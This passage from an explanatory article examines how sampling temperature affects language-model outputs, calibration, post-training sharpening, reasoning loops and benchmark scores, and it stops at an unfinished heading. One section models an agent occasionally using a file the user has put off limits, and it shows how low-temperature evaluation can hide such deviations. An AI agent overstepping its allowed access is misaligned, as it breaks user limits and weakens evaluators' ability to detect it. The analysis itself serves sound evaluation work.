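For example, a model might solve a problem by counting cases 55% of the time and by algebra 45% of the time. Counting leads to the answer 12 in 40% of attempts and to 15 in 60%. Algebra leads to 12 in 90% and to 15 in 10%. Overall, 12 has a probability of 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 62.5%. If each of these choices is a single token, 12 comes up 58% of the time at T = 0.5 and 42% at T = 0.25. Greedy decoding picks counting, then 15, so it never gives 12, the model's most common answer at T = 1. If temperature acted directly on the final answers, 12 would rise to 74% at T = 0.5.

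Wu and colleagues found that a model solves different subsets of problems at different temperatures. This is easier to explain if temperature changes which reasoning paths the model takes than if it only sharpens the distribution over a fixed set of answers.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that reasoning methods should sharpen the answer distribution directly, because whole-text sharpening makes different derivations of the same answer compete with each other. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured how much this competition can reduce accuracy. They drew eight solutions per problem at T = 1 and took a vote, first with equal weights and then with the weights implied by a sequence-level temperature of 0.25. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst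 case, on competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. Taking the first solution would have scored 21.5%, so for that model a text's likelihood was a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

Low token-level temperatures can also keep a model from reaching any answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it repeated the same long phrase at least 20 times. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model looped in 4%. In every reasoning model they tested, looping became less common as the temperature rose.

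One of their explanations uses the same arithmetic as the yes-or-no example. Suppose the training text goes back to an earlier step 30% of the time and moves forward 70% of the time, but the small model hasn't learned which of five forward steps is right, so it gives each 14%. Going back is now the most likely single option, so greedy decoding chooses it every time, and at T = 0.5 its share rises from 30% to 48%. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, and they acknowledge that the task doesn't capture everything that happens in real reasoning models.

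### Small chances over many agent steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in a series of steps, for instance by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Evaluators often want to know whether an agent ever does something it shouldn't, such as using a file that the user has put off limits. If the chance of such a deviation is d at each of n independent steps, the chance of at least one in a run is

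1 − (1 − d)^n

The same formula, with attempts in place of steps, gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct.

Suppose each step is a single choice between two tokens, and the learned probability of a deviation is 1%. The odds rule gives the deviation rate for one step, and the formula gives the rate for a run.

| Chance of at least one deviation | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
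|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 100 steps | 63% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 steps | over 99.9% | 76% | 10% | 0% |

An evaluator who watches 20 runs of 100 steps at T = 1 would expect to see a deviation in about 13 of them. At T = 0.5, there is an 82% chance that none of the runs contains one. Lowering the temperature can also overstate an agent's competence. If each deviation were a mistake that ruined the task, the success rate would be 37% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.7 and 99% at T = 0.5.

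These numbers depend heavily on assuming a two-way choice. If the agent could begin a deviation in ten different ways, each with probability 0.1%, the rate at T = 0.5 would fall to about 0.1% of 100-step runs. If instead the acceptable actions were split among 33 openings of 3% each and the deviation had a single opening, the rate would still be 29%.

The assumption that steps are independent matters at least as much. In a real run each step depends on the earlier ones, and agents deviate far more often on some tasks than on others. An average of 1% per step could come from 2% of tasks in which the agent has a 50% chance of deviating at each step and 98% in which it never deviates. About 2% of the runs would then contain a deviation at T = 1. The figure would be the same at T = 0.5, because lowering the temperature doesn't change an even split.

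## Does temperature one show what the model has learned?

T = 1 is the only temperature that leaves a model's probabilities exactly as training produced them. If the model was trained only to predict text, there is a good argument that these probabilities estimate how often each continuation occurs in its training data. But most models in use have also had post-training, which changes what the probabilities mean.

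### The argument from pretraining

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text. The training software adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The software calculates p with the ordinary softmax, without dividing the logits by anything.

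Suppose that token i follows a certain prompt a fraction q_i of the time in the data, and the model gives it probability p_i. Two lines show where the cross-entropy is lowest:

−sum_i q_i log p_i = −sum_i q_i log q_i + sum_i q_i log(q_i / p_i)

sum_i q_i log(q_i / p_i) ≥ sum_i q_i (1 − p_i / q_i) = 0

The first term on the right of the top line depends only on the data. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the bottom line shows that it can't be negative. It is zero only when every p_i equals q_i, so the cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the data's distribution. If dog, cat and rabbit made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the continuations in the data, a model that matched them would have a cross-entropy of 0.90. The sharpened probabilities at T = 0.5 would give 1.02, and the flattened ones at T = 2 would give 0.94.

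Real models don't reach this minimum, but the case for T = 1 doesn't require it. Dividing every logit by the same constant only requires rescaling the model's last layer, one of the simplest changes training can make. If another temperature fitted the data better overall, training would probably have made that change already. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the cross-entropy, and they expect training to find such "easy wins".

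One study tested this by measuring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For each question, the researchers drew 50 replies at T = 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where that share is 70%. More than 650 experiments covered models from four families on trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models (those with pretraining only), including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. At T = 0.5, a 70/30 split between two one-token answers becomes 84/16, so a lower temperature would make a calibrated model overconfident.

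The result didn't extend to written reasoning. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On the school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the samples gave a different one. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can't correct its confidence in an answer if it can't predict that answer when it starts writing.

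### How post-training can sharpen

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training then tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for reply y, π_ref is the starting model's distribution over whole replies, π is the trained model's distribution, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

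π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this solution back turns the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the solution, so nothing can score higher.

The penalty weight β divides the reward just as T divides a logit. If two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the odds in its favor become 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.02. This sharpening becomes part of the model's probabilities, so sampling at T = 1 reproduces it.

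*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out what this means when the rewards come from human preferences. A standard reward model sets the reward gap between two replies to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so the solution raises those odds to the power 1/β. If 80% of raters prefer one reply and the starting model is equally likely to give either, a model trained perfectly with β = 0.1 gives the preferred reply 99.9999% of the time. The paper reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

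This describes the ideal end point, and actual training may stop well short of it. Not every reward sharpens the distribution, either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), whether the solution is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers. A reward that favours the less likely of two answers can bring their probabilities closer together.

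Some recent training runs drop the penalty. Without it, if the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a model that spreads its probability over many correct answers scores the same as one that always gives the same correct answer, so the objective doesn't determine which of them training produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small penalty doesn't solve this, because a real model usually can't represent the ideal distribution, and training then tends towards a few valid answers.

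Reinforcement learning also does more than sharpen the model's answer distribution. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested how much of the improvement in a model's reasoning could come from a change in temperature. One variant of the training raised sampled accuracy on 512 held-out problems by 13.5 percentage points, and 11.9 points of that gain remained after the researchers used temperature to match the model's entropy before and after training. On problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong but it sometimes gave the right one, training raised accuracy without making the wrong answer more common, whereas sharpening would have lowered accuracy and made the wrong answer more common.

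### Which temperature does training use?

The replies rewarded in training are also sampled, so developers have to choose a temperature for training too. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the replies come from the model's own distribution only at T = 1. Two reports from November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) and *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), give T = 1 and top-p = 1 for training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also gives T = 1 for one of its models.

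Other developers chose different temperatures. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) used 0.7, and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) got better results at 0.85 than at 0.6 or 1. *TGRL* (2026) mixed replies sampled at a lower and a higher temperature, and got the best results when the higher one was 1.2. The choice is a compromise between variety and stability. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), training at 0.6 left almost no variety in the model's replies within about 100 steps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher temperatures improved results on programming tasks but could make training unstable.

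If a developer trained a model on replies sampled at temperature 0.7, the rewards were for its behaviour at that temperature. Sampling at T = 1 still gives the learned distribution, but the rewarded replies were not drawn from it.

Developers also often train at one temperature and test at another. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) trained at 1 and tested at 0.7. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained at 1 and tested at 0.6, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* tested with greedy decoding. So a published score may reflect neither the learned distribution nor the behaviour that training rewarded.

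### Random numbers before and after instruction tuning

Asking a model for a random number shows clearly what post-training can do, because the ideal distribution of answers is known. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions by asking for a random integer within a stated range and no other text.

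Ansari calculated the probabilities instead of sampling, so the results have no sampling error. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without this last factor, the probability of "1" would include replies that go on to "17". Ansari added the probabilities of the spellings with and without a leading space, and rescaled the results so that the probabilities of the valid answers sum to one.

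Fifteen pairs of models gave usable answers. The table shows five of these pairs for the range 1 to 30 at T = 1 without truncation. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all thirty numbers equally likely. It is 0 for a uniform distribution and 0.967 for a model that always gives the same number.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Top number, base | Top number, tuned |
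|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 tuned models were less uniform than their base models. The tuned Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, compared with 3.1% in the base model. Sampling settings contributed little to the difference. Setting top-p to 0.95 increased the distance from uniform by a median of only 0.035 across all the models.

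Tuning also changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 most often, with a probability of 17.8%, but the tuned version gave 15 with a probability of 99.3% and 17 with 0.04%. Lowering the base model's temperature couldn't have produced this, because 15 and 17 start with the same digit, so 17 would have stayed more likely than 15. For the range 1 to 100, the base models gave multiples of ten nearly as often as a uniform random choice would, while the tuned models almost never gave them.

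The study covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters and relies on one main prompt. It gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models a chat request with the start of the reply filled in, so some of the difference could come from the prompt format.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide better evidence about the cause in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to draw from five stated distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the distance between the answers and the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every stage of training, the average distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5. The base model scored 0.203,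 a version with much more pretraining, largely on code, scored 0.168, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of randomness, also found that instruction tuning mostly reduces variety.

Sampling at T = 1 doesn't show everything a model has learned, either. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to draw from the 70/30 distribution at T = 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. The model had this information, but its probabilities for a single draw didn't reflect it.

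### Can one temperature undo post-training?

If post-training only sharpened a model's probabilities, a temperature above one could restore them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found early evidence for this. Its base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated. Setting T = 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. That temperature raises the odds to the power 0.4, so 99% confidence in one of two answers falls to 86%.

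This was a quick experiment on single-token answers. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature couldn't repair. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a single temperature was too crude, because the size of the distortion varied from token to token. They trained a system to predict a temperature for each token, which improved calibration by at least 10% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

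*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared changing the temperature with fine-tuning models to match target distributions. No temperature matched fine-tuning's combination of valid answers and closeness to the target, even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results. For most models, the share of valid answers held steady up to T = 1.5 and then collapsed.

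The odds rule explains part of the difficulty. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more between the top two logits for some targets. Restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows at most 2. A temperature that corrects a one-token choice may also ruin longer text. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a preference-trained model to 1.4 to get more varied stories, some of the output broke down into fragments of code and non-words.

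T = 1 is still the best setting for observing a post-trained model's own probabilities, but those probabilities no longer estimate frequencies in human text. The base model, if available, is better for estimating those frequencies.

### Three things an evaluator may want

The right temperature depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model's learned distribution, its behavior as deployed, or the best performance it can reach.

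Measuring the learned distribution requires sampling at T = 1 with no truncation. This distribution is a property of the model, so it stays the same when a company changes its default settings, and two laboratories that measure it with the same prompts should agree apart from sampling noise. It is therefore the natural choice for comparing models or checking whether a stage of training made some behaviour more common. At a low temperature, an evaluation could count zero instances of a behaviour both before and after training made it ten times more likely in the learned distribution. The learned distribution is also the best starting point when nobody knows how others will run the model, as with open models that anyone can download.

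Measuring **behaviour as deployed** requires the temperature and truncation settings that the product uses. Users only see text sampled with those settings, so they are the right ones for estimating how many users will receive a harmful or mistaken reply. For rare replies, an estimate made at any other temperature can be far off. The result applies only to that configuration, though, and a later change to the settings can make it obsolete. If the product runs at T = 1 without truncation, one measurement can serve both purposes.

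To measure a model's **best attainable performance**, the evaluator has to search for the best temperature, since it isn't fixed. This is the right target for finding out whether a model can do something at all, such as solve a research problem or carry out a cyberattack, because a capable user could tune the settings too. A test at T = 1 can badly underestimate this performance, as it did for the base model in Karan and Du's experiments.

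The lowest temperature isn't always the best, especially when a model gets many attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave 120 AIME problems to a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning, using three temperatures and a top-p of 0.95. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts was 58.25% at T = 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. Differences this small could partly be noise, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance, so the evaluator should choose the temperature on one set of problems and measure the score on another.

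## How much do benchmark scores change with temperature?

A model's average score on a benchmark often changes by only a point or two between T = 0 and T = 1. But on programming tasks, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 can halve a small model's score, and above T = 1 some models stop giving usable answers. The effect depends on the task, the model and the number of attempts allowed per question.

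### Studies that found little change

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 on the same questions with five prompt styles, and on a larger set of 1,000 questions. Between T = 0 and T = 1, overall accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount for any model or prompt. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6. Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it makes results reproducible and did not seem to reduce accuracy.

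The statistical test could easily have missed a real change. It treats the results at each temperature as if they came from different questions, although the questions were the same, so the large differences between easy and hard questions hide small changes between temperatures. If temperature had no effect and the test suited the data, the p-values would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but seven of the nine models had one above 0.95.

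*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it uses newer models and compares results on the same questions at two temperatures. Its benchmark has 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A reply counts as complete if it gives every documented answer and no wrong one. Four open models answered all the questions at T = 0 and again at T = 1, with all other settings unchanged.

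| Complete replies | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93% | 20.66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81% | 16.00% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% |

The largest change was 0.46 percentage points, or five questions. The shares of partly correct and failed replies changed a little more, by up to about 1.5 points. The study followed recommended settings, which include truncation for three of the four models, so sampling at T = 1 was probably less random for those models than without truncation.

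### How an average can hide changes

A model's average score can stay the same across temperatures while its answers to individual questions change. Suppose an exam has two possible answers per question, and at T = 1 a model gets half the questions right 80% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time, for an average score of 50%. At T = 0.5, the odds rule turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, so the average is still 50%. Under greedy decoding, the model always gets the first half right and the second half wrong, which also averages 50%. Between T = 1 and greedy decoding, every question's success rate changes by 20 points, but the gains and losses cancel out.

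The gains and losses cancel exactly because the two halves of the benchmark are the same size. Lowering the temperature raises a model's score if it usually gets most of the questions right and reduces it if it usually gets most of them wrong.

| Average score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of questions at an 80% success rate, 30% at 20% | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| Half at each rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
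| 30% at an 80% success rate, 70% at 20% | 38% | 32% | 30% |

When there are more than two possible answers, lowering the temperature makes the right one more likely if it is already the most likely, even if its probability is below 50%. If the right answer has a probability of 40% at T = 1 and three wrong answers have 20% each, its probability rises to 57% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0. This is true of one-token answers, but not always of answers that follow written reasoning, as the counting and algebra example showed.

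Renze and Guven's results include an example of this cancellation. On two of their ten subject exams, the logic games from a law school admission test and the mathematics from a college admission test, GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures. This was because the model got each question either always right or always wrong at T = 0, while its results were more mixed at higher temperatures. Accuracy on individual problems changed, but the exam average stayed about the same. Success rates across the study's questions also clustered near 0% and 100%, which left little room for temperature to change the average.

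### How success on one question varies with temperature

At T = 0, a model's success rate on a question is either 100% or zero. At very high temperatures its output is noise, and its success rate is close to zero on questions that can't be answered by guessing. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured success rates between these extremes in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They tested four open models with up to 20 billion parameters on three benchmarks, covering programming, mathematics and stories that test whether a model can track what each character believes. For each question they typically drew 1,500 replies at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

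On nearly every question, the success rate followed one of two curves as the temperature rose. On some questions it started at 100% at T = 0 and fell steadily. On the others it started at 0%, rose to a single peak and then fell. Many questions of the second kind are fairly easy and peak just above T = 0, which suggests that the model needs only a little randomness to avoid the wrong answer it gives under greedy decoding.

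The second curve can appear even when the answer is a single token. Suppose the second answer is right in the earlier example, where the five answers have learned probabilities of 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10%. Its probability rises from 30% at T = 1 to about 36% at T = 0.33. As T falls further toward zero, the probability shifts to the top answer, which is wrong, and the success rate drops to zero.

A benchmark's curve is the average of the curves for its questions. If lowering the temperature raises accuracy on some questions and reduces it on others, the changes can offset each other and produce the nearly flat line that Renze and Guven saw.

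### Several attempts at each question

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can change with temperature even when the average score doesn't. At a 20% success rate, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11%, so pass@10 is 89%. At T = 0.5 the success rate falls to 6% and pass@10 to 45%. At T = 0 all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, so pass@10 is zero. Questions with an 80% success rate have a pass@10 of practically 100% at all three temperatures, so they don't offset the drop.

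| Exam with half its questions at 80% and half at 20% | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

Evaluators usually draw more than k replies and work out pass@k from the whole batch. If c of N replies are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain no correct one.

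Wu and colleagues used this formula on four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, the average score over 1,024 attempts was nearly the same at every temperature, but pass@1,024 varied. They argue that the average depends mostly on easy questions, while pass@k at large k depends on rare successes on hard ones. This is a fair objection to citing Renze and Guven as evidence that temperature doesn't affect reasoning.

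They also pooled attempts from all their temperatures and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Across the models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6. For Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, the share rose from 60% to 73%.

That comparison favors the mixture, because the pooled runs had about twelve times as many attempts. As a check, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts at T = 0.7 on the AIME problems, and found no valid solutions to problems it hadn't already solved within the first 1,024. But the check covered only one model and 30 problems.

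Their evidence that some problems are solvable only at particular temperatures is also weak. In their main example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have a 14% chance of failing every attempt at T = 0.9.

Orly and colleagues made the fairer comparison by giving every strategy the same number of attempts, k. They calculated the best way to divide the k attempts among many temperatures. This mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of the advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit each k.

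Mixing temperatures gains little, as a simple example shows. Suppose two hard questions each have a 4% success rate at their own best temperature and zero at the other's. With ten attempts at each temperature, the chance of solving each question is 34%. Twenty attempts at a compromise temperature give a 33% chance if both questions have a 2% success rate there, and 46% if they have a 3% rate. Splitting the attempts therefore helps only if the compromise gives less than about half the best success rate. Orly and colleagues found that the temperatures that work for questions of similar difficulty usually overlap enough for a compromise to do better than that.

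Temperature affects a pass@10 score mainly through the questions that a model typically needs around ten attempts to solve. With ten attempts, the model almost always solves a question with a 50% success rate and almost never solves one with a 0.01% rate, whatever the temperature. Pass@1,000 depends on harder questions, so the best temperature for it may not be the best for pass@10. Evaluators who compare models on pass@k therefore have to choose a temperature for that k, because one that does well on single attempts may not do well on many.

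### Greedy decoding against sampling at one

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 without truncation. It tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, and averaged the sampled scores over 16 to 128 runs. The table shows the change in points from greedy decoding to T = 1, calculated from the paper's published scores.

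| Benchmark | Task | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | −15.8 | −26.7 to −5.5 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult technical requests | −3.9 | −7.6 to +0.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −3.8 | −11.5 to −0.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions | −0.9 | −2.7 to +2.9 |
| MixEval | Short answers | −0.7 | −2.1 to +0.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests | +0.4 | −2.4 to +2.4 |

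The multiple-choice result agrees with Renze and Guven, but their conclusion doesn't extend to programming. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% to 31.8%, and even GPT-4 Turbo lost 5.5 points. A likely reason is that one badly chosen token can stop a program from running, whereas a clumsy word in an explanation often does no harm.

Song and colleagues found no link between a model's size and how much its score varied from run to run. But in their results for three Qwen2 models, the larger ones lost less of their greedy score under sampling. On HumanEval, the score fell by 61% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 45% for the one with 1.5 billion, and 29% for the one with 7 billion.

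Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 can change newer models' scores too. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures in this range. Ministral-3 14B's score fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1, while the scores of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. The other three models scored lower as temperature rose when they answered without written reasoning.

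### What happens above one

Scores fall much more at high temperatures. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models on six abilities at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 0.9. The models' ability to follow instructions changed little up to T = 1 and then dropped suddenly. The drop came between 1.0 and 1.3 for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, between 1.3 and 1.6 for those with 6 to 13 billion, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for those with 40 to 80 billion.

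The effect of temperature on scores also varied with the task. For summaries, the largest gap between a model's scores at its best and worst temperatures, as a percentage of its score, was 154% among the small models and 4% among the large ones. For translation, the figures were 192% and 77%. These percentages exaggerate changes in models with low scores. The large group also had only three models, so size may not be the only cause of the difference between the groups.

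La Rosa found that size is a poor guide to how much an individual model's score falls as temperature rises. Thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters answered 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, three times at each temperature. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, but Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, lost less than one. Post-training matters as well. Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B, lost 19 points.

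The six models that collapsed mostly failed to finish their replies. In each, the share of replies that hit the length limit without a correct answer, or gave no readable answer, rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished replies with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. The sample replies from Llama-3.1-8B begin sensibly and then turn into strings of unrelated words. A low score at T = 1.3 is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have answered the question. Evaluators can detect the problem without knowing the right answers by counting unfinished and unreadable replies. On GSM8K, where the replies are about half as long, only two of the thirteen models lost more than 12 points.

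### When greedy decoding lowers the score

Reasoning models are an important exception to the advantage of low temperatures, because of the looping described earlier. Pipis and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, looped in 76% of its greedy responses to AIME problems, while a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Greedy decoding can therefore lower scores most on the questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Google warns against low temperatures for its Gemini 3 models for a similar reason.

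Accuracy can be much lower with greedy decoding than with sampling. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at T = 0.6 on one set of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% at T = 0.6. The paper attributes both gaps to loops and replies that hit the length limit.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a copy of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, cut the share of looping replies from 28.8% to 18.0%, and shortened the average reply from about 10,200 tokens to 7,300. The higher temperature did not help the compressed Qwen3-8B, which was too badly damaged and looped almost every time at both settings, scoring 16 to 17%.

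Pan and colleagues saw no comparable drop at T = 0 in the four reasoning models they tested, which were answering short factual questions rather than working through long mathematical problems.

### Do model rankings change?

Changing the temperature reverses the order of two models when it raises the lower score, relative to the higher one, by more than the gap between them. In Pan and colleagues' test, neighbouring models were at least 1.5 points apart and no score moved by more than half a point, so the ranking stayed the same.

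Switching from greedy decoding to T = 1 changes the order of some of the seven models that Song and colleagues tested. By the published scores, three of the 21 possible pairs swap places on each of HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU-Redux, two on each of Arena-Hard and MixEval, and none on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 and Llama-3-8B scored 23.5 with greedy decoding, but at T = 1 they scored 16.1 and 18.4. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B fell from third place to fifth.

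MMLU-Redux had as many ranking swaps as HumanEval, even though its scores changed far less, because some of its models scored close together and Llama-3-8B, unlike the rest, did better when sampled. Rankings can therefore still change when the average score changes little. The top of the table was steadier than the middle. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first at both settings on four of the six benchmarks. On the other two, it was second to Yi-1.5-34B by less than a point at one setting and first at the other.

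The reversals can be large above T = 1. In La Rosa's test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 13 points above Qwen3-1.7B at T = 0.7 and 15 points below it at T = 1.3. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B tied at 48% at T = 0.7, but at T = 1.3 Llama-3.1-8B scored 10% and Qwen3-1.7B scored 47%. The test had only 50 questions, so many of the smaller reorderings could be noise, but these changes are too large for that.

Using a single temperature for every model can also distort a comparison, because it may suit some models and make others repeat themselves endlessly. The engineering tests used T = 0 for answers without reasoning and each model's default, usually about 1, for answers with reasoning. That is reasonable for measuring the best attainable performance, but part of any gap between answers with and without reasoning may come from the difference in temperature.

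The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after training. In *Beyond Sharpening*, 25 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy score on MATH-500 from 9.4% to 63.4%. The low starting score probably reflects loops more than a lack of mathematical ability, since the model often repeated the problem instead of solving it. For the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the same kind of training raised the score by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the researchers made the model answer at the length limit, both before and after training, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so most of the apparent gain came from finishing within the limit.

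## How much do measured opinions, choices and rare behaviours change?

Averaging partly protects an accuracy score from the effects of temperature, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The score also doesn't depend on which wrong answer the model gives. A survey of a model's opinions has neither protection, because its result is the frequency of each answer.

Suppose 70% of the public supports a policy, and so do 70% of a model's replies at T = 1. Under the odds rule, the model's support rises to 84% at T = 0.5, 14 points above the public's. Under greedy decoding, every reply supports the policy. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for voters or customers usually care about the minority view too, and here it shrinks from 30% to 16% and then disappears.

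### A choice between two brands

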